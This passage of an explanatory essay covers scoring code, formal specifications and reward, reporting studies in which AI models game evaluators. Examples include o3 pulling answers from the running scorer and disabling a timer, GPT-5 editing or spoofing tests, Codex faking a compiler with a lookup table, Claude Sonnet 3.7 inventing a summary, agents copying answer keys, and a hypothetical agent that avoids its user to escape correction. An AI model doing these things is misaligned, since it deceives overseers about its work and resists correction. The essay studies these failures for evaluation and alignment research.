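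A proof that a program meets this specification rules out every output with the wrong value. But the specification accepts both 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 for 3, since both lists have the right value. An author who wants no unnecessary zeros has to add that condition. Henniger and colleagues require a proof that only one output is acceptable, which would fail here and alert her to the missing condition.

In 2025, at least one of the language models tested solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing and checking proofs. A language model compared translated specifications with their sources, partly to catch cases where the translator had replaced a difficult condition with one that is always true. In the hand-checked sample of successes, 9% of the specifications were still too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Their proofs were valid, but for different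 tasks from the ones intended.

Mathematicians have the same problem when they translate conjectures into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) uses the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one. The translation may be wrong, the original wording may leave out details, or the original wording may not say what its author meant. Each of these is harder to fix than the one before for someone who knows Lean but not the mathematical subject.

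*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) reports an error of the first kind in an existing Lean version of a conjecture about Sidon sets. A Sidon set is a set of numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. The conjecture was that every finite Sidon set is part of a perfect difference set modulo some number $v$, meaning a set whose differences give every non-zero remainder exactly once. The Lean version accidentally allowed $v=0$. Two numbers are equal modulo 0 only if they are the same number, so that case concerns all the integers instead of a finite set of remainders. ChatGPT wrote the whole Lean proof, but the researchers wrote their own statement of the conjecture, checked it by hand and proved several facts that should hold if the translation was right.

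In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had solved problem 728 on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website's wording was vague. The proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. The proof checker could not have resolved this doubt, because it has no access to what Erdős meant. Two days later, Aristotle produced a further formal proof, building on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro, and people then regarded the problem as fully solved.

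Formalising a problem can also expose gaps in the original. Erdős's problem 978 asks whether a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ takes infinitely many values that aren't divisible by the $(k-2)$th power of any prime. After several attempts to formalise it, mathematicians added conditions, including that no single prime's $(k-2)$th power divides every value of $f$. Without that condition, the answer is trivially no for some polynomials. The Formal Conjectures project, which Google DeepMind started, regularly runs AI systems on its statements, partly to find ones that need revision.

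AI systems now sometimes write the formal statement of a problem as well as the proof. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), a system called AxiomProver received a description of an open problem in words and a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. It returned the formal statement in one file and the proof in another. A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof but still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, because the checker would also accept a proof if the system had stated an easier problem and proved that.

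### Model judgements inside the program

A program can score qualities that plain code cannot, such as whether an explanation is clear, by asking a language model for judgements and combining them by fixed rules. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such programs in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* to decide whether an AI agent should replace a draft answer with a revision. They printed two of the programs in full.

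The later program has eleven criteria. Ordinary code computes two of them, a length check and a measure of repetition. A language model scores the other nine from 0 to 1, using short definitions such as "Are the content and reasoning actually correct?" If $c$ is the score for correctness and $s$ is the weighted sum of the other ten, the total is

$$(0.5\,c + s)(0.4 + 0.6\,c), \qquad 0 \le s \le 0.45.$$

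A reader can work out how this formula treats some answers without running it. No answer can score more than 0.95, and one that the model judges completely incorrect can't score more than 0.18. Following the user's instructions has a weight of only 0.1, so an otherwise perfect answer that ignores all of them still gets 0.85. Someone who thinks that is too lenient can change the weight.

The nine judgements are much harder to predict. One task asked for the weight of the $j$th odd number when the sum of the first $n$ squares is written as a weighted sum of odd numbers. The agent's draft correctly derived $n-j+1$. The judging model gave the draft 0 for correctness, and the diagnosis was that the weight must not depend on $n$, which is wrong. In response, the agent deleted the derivation but kept the answer, and the judging model gave the revised draft 1 for correctness.

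| | Correctness | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with derivation | 0 | 0.167 |
| Same answer without derivation | 1 | 0.950 |

Changing the correctness score alone would have raised the draft's total to about 0.92. The formula shows exactly how much that judgement affects the total, but nothing in the program shows why the model changed it. A separate model that evaluated the results preferred the draft.

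Xu and colleagues tested candidate programs by damaging one property of an answer and checking whether the program scored the original higher, counting ties as failures. The program above passed in 71 of 96 new cases where they had removed important content, and in 57 of 96 where they had added irrelevant material. These tests measure the program's judgements by experiment, as OpenAI had to do with a preference for goblins, but here testers can use the criteria to decide what to test.

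The judgements were still informative on average. In one writing benchmark, an independent scoring model rated 99 of the 158 revisions that the programs accepted as better than the drafts, and 33 as worse. Among the 309 rejected revisions, it rated 132 as better and 123 as worse.

The judging model ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, and the system stored its scores for reuse. Reproducing the scores requires the same model as well as the program.

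## Whether the solver should see the scoring code

People need to read scoring code before a search or training run relies on it, especially if a language model wrote it. Whether the solver should read it too is a separate question. *CraftBench-UE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work in the game software Unreal Engine, hides it from agents during the task. The surrounding program removes the verifiers and reference solutions and replaces the contents of the tests with stubs, so that the project still compiles. If the program detects that an agent could see evaluation material, it excludes the attempt from scoring. But the public release includes the verifiers, reference solutions and agents' submissions, so anyone can check how the scores were produced. A later model might find those files online or have trained on them, so this arrangement protects the first round of testing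 better than later ones.

### What a solver gains from reading

Showing the solver the scoring code gives it an exact specification of the goal. The "Hello world" puzzle would be almost impossible to solve without seeing its source code. The code also contains limits that a description may omit, such as the maximum running time. In the STOP experiment, GPT-4 made fewer non-trivial improvements when it had only an English description.

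Hiding a scoring rule can even make it less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, such as loan applicants who try to raise their credit scores. It defines the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error when people have to guess the rule minus its error when they can read it. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), this was the first work to show that this difference can be positive, so publishing the rule can reduce errors.

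Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose original credit score is at least 600, and every applicant can raise their score by up to 50 points. The lender sets the bar at 650. If applicants know this, everyone who started at 600 or above can reach the bar and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes. If they think the bar is 630, someone who started at 610 stops at 630, and the lender turns away a good applicant.

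Publishing the cutoff works here because the lender knows how far applicants can change their scores and has allowed for it. The author of scoring code rarely knows this about a solver. A language model, for example, may find a way to raise its score that the author never considered.

### Fitting the tests instead of the task

A solver can also use what it reads to get a high score without doing the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The agents received a description and visible tests, most of which covered one feature at a time. Held-out tests then combined the same features.

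One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the stored output for each program. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

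Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the difference between the two pass rates. This measure is too broad because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, passing the visible tests and failing the held-out ones is not enough to show reward hacking. The difference does measure how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

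When Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

How much a shortcut matters also depends on why someone set the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to construct a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The task materials identified a published network with the smallest possible number of comparisons. The agent submitted that network without searching for one and got full marks. The copied network works just as well for someone who needs to sort lists, but it doesn't show a researcher whether the agent can discover one.

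Shao and colleagues therefore call a score misleading only if the set-up exposed a shortcut, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. A scoring file that the agent could have opened but never did would not count. Where they can compare two scores for the same task, they measure the inflation as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. In their paired comparisons it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00.

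### How often o3 gamed two sets of tasks

The best-known evidence against showing the solver the scoring code comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks where the model could see the entire scoring function, it gamed about 30% of its runs.

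One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code calculated the correct answer, ran o3's program, compared the two results and measured the time. o3's program searched the running scorer for the correct answer and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step the timer relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. A solver that didn't know how the scorer worked would have had trouble writing such a program.

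METR suggests that seeing the scoring function may have made it easier for o3 to bypass, and may also have prompted o3 to think about doing so. METR's other two possible explanations are that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and that the two sets of tasks used different scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools.

METR also searched for gaming differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it checked unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found gaming. On HCAST, people reviewed runs that a language model had flagged as suspicious. This difference may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. When METR tried both the flagging model and the check for high scores on the same runs of an older model, it found five cases of gaming, four of which the flagging model caught. Five cases is a tiny sample, though, and the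 comparison between HCAST and RE-Bench still can't isolate the effect of visibility.

METR also tested whether instructions would help, running o3 20 times with each of four additions to the prompt. The task was to speed up a script that trains a language model. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it planned to game the task in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to game it in 14 of 20 runs.

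Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics processor task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, used the same script task. The new script had to produce nearly the same model as the original script, so the simplest shortcut was to copy the original model and skip the training. o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. Forbidding it to copy the model didn't help, and neither did a longer and clearer prompt. Adding a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the gamed runs to three out of ten. Because there were so few runs and a language model judged them, the result mainly shows that the prompt's wording can matter. Neither METR nor the replication ran the same task with the scoring code hidden.

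### Tests that contradict the description

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did vary access while keeping the tasks the same. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the unit tests to contradict the task descriptions. In some tasks they altered one expected output. For example, one function had to count certain numbers between 10 and 20, and they changed the expected count from 2, which was correct, to 3. In other tasks they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so no ordinary program could pass both.

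The models were instructed to follow the description and not to change the tests, so any model that passed had broken the rules. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test or counted how many times a test had called it. In one case, GPT-5 created an error code that Python treated as equal to any text, so it matched two different expected values.

The next table compares three levels of access on the tasks made from the software bugs in SWE-bench.

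| Access to the tests | Gaming | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Common, for example 54% for GPT-5 on tasks with conflicting tests | The normal level |
| Read only | Prevents edits, but not other methods | About the same |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Lower |

Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed the tests mainly by editing them. It is easy to recommend because it has few drawbacks and honest work seldom requires changing the tests.

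Hiding the tests almost guarantees that gaming will disappear, because a model that can't see a test has no reason to return the wrong value the test requires. The fall in gaming is therefore less informative than it looks. Zhong and colleagues report that most of the few remaining passes came from code that seemed designed to tolerate unexpected tests. The drop in honest performance is more useful evidence, because the design didn't guarantee it. Hiding the tests took away information that the models needed to do what the author wanted.

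Instructions had a much larger effect here than in METR's experiment, at least on short tasks. On the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, GPT-5 gamed 92% of tasks with a loose prompt. The rate fell to 1% with the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not try to make the code fit the test. The same change lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

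Zhong and colleagues then let the models end a task by submitting a request for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker.

METR's additions mostly told o3 what not to do. The strict prompt and the request for help also gave the model another acceptable way to finish. That could explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differed. An author who shows the tests to a model can reduce gaming by letting it report that the tests are wrong.

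### The same searches with and without the source

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of visible scoring code. It introduces EvoTrias, which evolves programs and normally keeps its evaluator private, and compares it with CORAL, which gives coding agents control of the search and by default points them to the evaluator's source. CORAL ran with either one agent or four.

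Each system ran three times with the source exposed and three times with it protected. In the exposed runs, the prompts pointed the agents to the source. In the protected runs, the prompts included an instruction not to read it, and a separate program blocked any attempt. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of access and instructions.

The task was to write a filter that removes noise from a signal. The evaluator ran each filter on five fixed signals and gave it a score for qualities such as smoothness and accuracy. Ai and colleagues then scored the final filters on two sets of new signals. One contained 25 signals of the same five kinds, and the other contained 20 signals from a wider range, with other kinds of noise. The average scores were:

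| System | Evaluator source | Original signals | New signals, same kinds | New signals, wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

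Showing the solver the scoring code raised the score on the original signals by an average of 0.093. The gain was 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds and only 0.009 on the wider range of signals. A user who saw only the original scores would have greatly overestimated the benefit for unfamiliar signals.

Ai and colleagues printed parts of a filter that CORAL wrote using one agent, with the scoring code visible. The filter classified each signal as one of the five kinds, then applied a method designed for that kind. According to a comment in the code, the settings were "tuned per signal type against the grader's fixed seeds". The filter scored 0.809 on the original signals but 0.688 on the wider range. A filter that EvoTrias wrote without seeing the scoring code estimated the noise from each signal and used the same method for all of them. Its score rose slightly on the wider range, from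 0.719 to 0.730. Since different systems wrote the two filters, the comparison illustrates how the overfitting happened but doesn't measure the effect of exposure.

The same results also partly support showing the solver the scoring code. The exposed version of every system did better than the protected one on new signals of the same kinds, and the exposed version of CORAL with one agent also did better on the wider range. Reading the source may have helped the agents understand what a good filter should do.

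Part of that gain could still come from gaming the scoring rule. The CORAL filter also copied the last value of the noisy signal into its output, which reduced the penalty for lagging behind the signal to zero. All three sets of signals used the same scoring rule, so this trick would earn points on all three. Testing a program on new cases can show whether it was fitted to the old ones, but not whether it exploits the scoring rule.

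The evidence that exposure made filters worse is weak. The score on the wider range fell by 0.020 for EvoTrias and for CORAL with four agents, which could easily be chance. In another experiment in the same paper, three EvoTrias runs with a protected evaluator and apparently the same settings averaged 0.760 on the original signals instead of 0.733, a difference of 0.027. The increases on the original signals, which ranged from 0.070 to 0.129, are more convincing.

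Ai and colleagues also tried a task with a single fixed goal, packing 26 circles into a square. Showing the solver the scoring code changed the score by less than 1%. The code scores the arrangement the author wants, so there are no sample cases to overfit. The factoring puzzle is similar, because its code states the whole task. Showing the code is riskier when it checks only a sample of a larger task, as unit tests do.

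### Showing the answers

The answer key is the part of a scoring program that a solver can exploit most easily. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 34 machine learning tasks, which involved training models to make predictions, such as the price of a house. Each task had a public evaluation file, which included the correct answers, and a private set that the agents could not see. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one.

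In 403 of 1,326 runs, the 13 agents tested used the public answers to raise their scores improperly. This happened in every task, and the agents usually copied the answers into their predictions or trained on them. In a smaller preliminary test, all ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public file but stayed near 81% on the private set.

The agents that did better on the private data also tended to exploit the public answers more often. When the user pressed harder for a higher score, the first exploitation came at round 4 on average, instead of round 20. In a separate test, an explicit instruction not to exploit the evaluation reduced the exploitation rate from 100% to 8.3%.

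The study shows what can happen when a solver has the answers and someone keeps asking for a higher score. It does not show that reading a scoring rule has the same effect. A solver that reads the code for calculating accuracy can learn how it will be judged, but not the price of any house.

### Showing tests for finished work

Some tests are worth showing to the solver because it has little to gain from gaming them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied agents that build software through a series of requests, each adding to the code from the previous ones. In one comparison, an agent took over a project in which all the earlier requests were complete. The agent could see the tests for those requests in one version but not in the other. The tests for the new request were hidden in both.

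Seeing the earlier tests raised the success rate on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models with clean results in both versions. According to Cuadron and Gupta, this is because the tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on.

These tests were part of the grading because the new code also had to keep the old features working. But the existing code already passed them, so an agent could not raise its score by storing their answers. The study didn't measure gaming.

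### Publishing the objective and keeping the cases private

Many authors publish the objective, the constraints, the meaning of the metric and the limits on time and attempts, but withhold the test cases and the evaluator's source. EvoTrias normally works this way. After each submission, the evaluator returns only the candidate's validity, its score and some summary measurements. Where possible, the evaluator runs as a separate service, so the agent has no source file to open.

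If the scoring code is hidden from the solver, as tests are in a programming contest, the solver can't copy answers out of the source. The author can still give reviewers the complete code.

Hidden code can leak through its scores, however. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no answers and the evaluator returns the exact accuracy. A solver can submit "yes" for every question, then change one answer at a time. The correct answer is "no" if the accuracy rises and "yes" if it falls. After at most 101 submissions, the solver knows the whole answer key.

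*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a less extreme case. An agent had trained legitimate models to detect attacks on computer networks, but it still had to set a threshold for how certain the models should be before reporting an attack. It wrote a program that tried different thresholds on the hidden evaluator and kept the one with the highest accuracy. The records contain 128 calls to the evaluator. The agent didn't need the evaluator's source code to do this, much as AlphaEvolve exploited the straight lines in the triangle problem without knowing that its numbers described graphs.

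An author can limit the number of calls, return less detail or keep a final test whose score the solver never sees. The first two measures also make honest work harder. In the BOBA study, one round of feedback that named the failed tests helped agents about as much as three rounds that revealed only that their code had failed. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests failed raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised gaming on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

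The middle course gives up much of the original idea of specifying tasks as code. The author still has a determinate specification, but the solver again works from a description in words, with its usual gaps. Closing those gaps takes a lot of work. Cuadron and Gupta had models attempt each request from its description alone, then looked for behaviour that the hidden tests required but the description left out. Three models from different families also compared every description with its tests, and two of them rewrote the rejected descriptions until all three accepted the same text. The typical description was 493 words, while the typical request added 31 lines of test code.

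When the scoring code is hidden, the solver also loses the ability to check its own answers. Schuster and colleagues designed their puzzles so that a solver could always tell whether it had succeeded. Without the real tests, an agent has to write its own or judge the result by reading it, and current models do both poorly. Agents in the BOBA study often reported wrong work as finished because it passed tests they had written. When ten models reviewed finished code, they judged it correctly only 53% of the time.

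Some authors could keep more of the original idea by publishing the scoring rule as code and withholding only the cases. In the notation $f(y, x)$, the solver would see $f$ but not the values of $x$ that the evaluator uses, and it could check its answers on cases it made up. For the noise filter, the author could publish the code that calculates the score and draw new signals for the final test. Ai and colleagues compared only full exposure with full protection, so their results don't show how well this would work. Withholding the signals would make it harder to tune a filter to five particular ones, but a solver could still find the trick of copying the last value, and the author would have to change the scoring rule to stop it.

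## Whether a trained system adopts the goal its scoring code states

How developers used scoring code partly determines what a trained model will try to do later, when no scoring code is running. Hiding the code from a solver doesn't determine this.

### Selection, training and planning

This function scores a robot that pushes objects around a small grid:

```
def score(state):
    return state.diamonds_in_goal - state.rocks_in_goal
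```

Developers can use scoring code to select a control program by searching for the one with the highest score. Even if the score depends on diamonds, the winning program may be a fixed list of moves, with no copy of the scoring code and nothing that represents a diamond.

Developers can also use the scoring function as the reward when training the robot's neural network. When training ends, they usually stop running the function, and from then on the robot's behaviour depends on the network.

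In planning, the robot itself runs the function. It predicts where each possible plan would leave the objects, scores the predictions and carries out the highest-scoring plan. Chess programs that look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions work roughly this way.

Suppose a developer changes the minus sign in the scoring code to a plus after the robot is finished. The selected program and the trained network behave as before, but the planning robot starts collecting rocks as well as diamonds, without retraining, because it uses the function to rank outcomes. Only planning makes the scoring code the system's goal by construction. The code may still state the wrong goal, and the planning robot may predict badly, but the robot has no other objective. Formal final goals such as QACI depend on an AI that uses its goal to rank outcomes in this way.

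A language model that reads scoring code in its prompt can work out which outputs would score well, but whether it tries to produce them depends on its training.

### A planner that can edit its own score

The planning robot could judge a plan by running its current copy of `score` on the predicted state, or by predicting what number its scoring program will return when that state occurs. The two methods give the same number unless the program changes before then, and the robot may be able to change it.

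*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analysed this problem with a similar grid of rocks and diamonds, in which the agent can step on tiles that change how much each object is worth. An agent that maximises the reward it will observe sets both values to 1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

Their first remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. At every step, the agent judges all predicted futures by the reward function it has now. If $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ holds the settings of the reward function at that time, an agent choosing at time $k$ stops maximising the first of these sums and maximises the second:

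$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Suppose the agent receives one score at the end. It can either bring three diamonds to the goal area or spend the time editing its scoring function to return 100 for every state.

| Action | Result | Score from the later function | Score from the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect diamonds | Three diamonds in the goal area | 3 | 3 |
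| Edit the function | Nothing in the goal area | 100 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the score its function will return later edits the function, but an agent that judges outcomes by its present function collects the diamonds, because the present function gives an empty goal area 0 no matter what an edited function would return.

The same agent may have a reason to prevent people from changing its function. In Everitt and colleagues' example, the function wrongly gives 1 point for each rock and −1 for each diamond, and a user will reverse these values if the agent passes by. If the agent avoids the user, it will collect two rocks, worth 2 points by its present function. If it meets the user, it will collect two diamonds instead, worth −2 points by its present function. An agent that foresees these outcomes will therefore walk around the user.

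Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current function will govern all its later choices. It then expects to collect two rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the meeting. The user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds. But such an agent also has no reason to protect a correct function from accidents. It may also undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds.

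The analysis rests on three assumptions:

1. The contents of the reward function affect the world only through the agent's choices. Otherwise, the agent might rewrite the function to convince others that it will cooperate.
2. The contents carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores future changes to its function doesn't need this assumption.
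3. The score for a moment depends only on the state of the world at that moment, not on what the function has become by then.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings won't fully meet these conditions. Their argument also covers only tampering with the function, not mistakes in it. The agent that loosened an energy grid's safety thresholds would still do so under this design, because its current function rewards fewer outages. They treat interference with the function's inputs as a separate problem with its own remedies. For example, if a function scores camera images, an agent may still gain by blocking the lens.

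Another approach has the agent learn the intended function from the user, much as inverse reward design treats written code as evidence of that function. In the grid, this agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. Its incentive to gather information could still lead it to interrogate the user by force. It may also ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express what they want.

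### What a reward does to a network

Developers train today's language models with rewards but do not normally build them to run a reward function on predicted outcomes. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting a network trained this way to have reward as its goal. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza when it could have only one.

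The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, shows why Turner doubts that training produces such agents. After the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$, the rule changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the same action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The reward only multiplies the step, so a reward of 1 strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and a reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. The rule doesn't give the network the reward as an input or build in a desire for it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network's thinking.

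Critics replied that this argument covers only some systems. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting it to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's choices without teaching it to predict their consequences. Examples are REINFORCE and PPO, and developers have often used PPO for language models. The argument doesn't cover an agent that plans by predicting its own reward, and some critics expect the most capable systems to plan that way.

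Another reply is that the training algorithm is designed to raise reward, but the network it produces may pursue a different goal.

The most important objection to Turner's argument is that training could select for a wish for reward. Such a wish would help a model score well on almost any task, so training would tend to strengthen it if it ever influenced the model's actions. The equation allows this because it strengthens whatever led to a high score. Turner's argument therefore shows only that reward need not become a network's goal.

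### One score, several goals

The red and blue doors that Hubinger and colleagues used to explain inner alignment were hypothetical. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case, in which Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it.

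Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent kept its skill at running and jumping but used it to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, and so was the agent's behaviour during training.

Moving the coin around during training would separate wanting the coin from running right, but it would not separate either of them from every other possible goal. The table adds a hypothetical player that can form beliefs about how the game keeps score:

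| The player's goal | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin somewhere else | Player believes that only a gem scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Run to the right | Gets the coin | May miss the coin | Runs to the right |
| Score highly | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the gem |

A model's grader is the process that scores its outputs. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and uses those beliefs to guide its behaviour. They point out that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward in every environment, so the training algorithm does not penalise it.

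### Gaming scores that were not part of training

If reward training taught only task-specific skills and habits, it should have little effect on how models treat unfamiliar scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a customer service bot could avoid bad ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

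They compared four pairs of open-weight models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 32% would take a rate of 20% to about 26%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The developers had trained all these models on mathematics and coding problems that a program could check, though some also on a broader set of tasks with reward models.

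In one data-entry task, the instructions said that a program would check the answers, and one of the task files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring program, `reward.py`, and found that it checked only the format. The model then invented a summary of an article it had never seen.

Training may have caused the increases by rewarding similar exploits, or by teaching a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Some of the earlier models also struggled to make progress on the harder tasks, so they had fewer chances to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not examine the training runs of the leading commercial models to find out which of these factors mattered.

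The results show that reward training can change behaviour in situations very different from the tasks that the training code scored. But a model's behaviour when it games a quota would look the same whether its goal is the score, it takes the quota as its instructions, or it has learned to finish tasks by any means.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to separate these motives by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model under study on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks.

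Most of the preferences concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\big(R/(1-R)\big)$ and the other party always wants the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

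The documents contrasted the grader's preferences with another party's because documents about only one party had given misleading results. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve of that law, and adopted the style. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version aimed to please.

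They then studied checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did. Results changed much less in comparisons that didn't involve the grader.

A further test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task. OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded. The models broke the promise at these rates:

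| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logit scale, the difference grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded, so it would have looked better than the early one on a test in which the grader rewards honesty.

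These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something in the documents favoured the grader. Their definition includes models that seek approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification, so the results don't show that any model values reward for its own sake. The promise test doesn't offer Turner's choice between reward and task completion, because the grader rewards completing the task. Still, the late checkpoint's behaviour is hard to explain as a fixed habit of finishing tasks, since its choice depended so strongly on what it believed about the grader.

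The effect may not be general. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, and it used a different model. Olmo models also had the smallest rise in gaming in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparison, although the earlier Olmo model in that comparison had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

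### Why varied training might encourage reward-seeking

Developers usually vary the training so that a model won't mistake a local pattern, such as the position of a coin, for the goal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking, if the amount of computing stays the same.

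As a simplified example, suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. The general habit starts with a millionth of the influence of each specific one. Each round of training doubles the influence of any habit that helps with that round's task, and the developers can run at most 40 rounds.

| Kinds of task | Doublings of each specific habit | Doublings of the general habit | Influence of the general habit relative to a specific one |
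|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.000001 |
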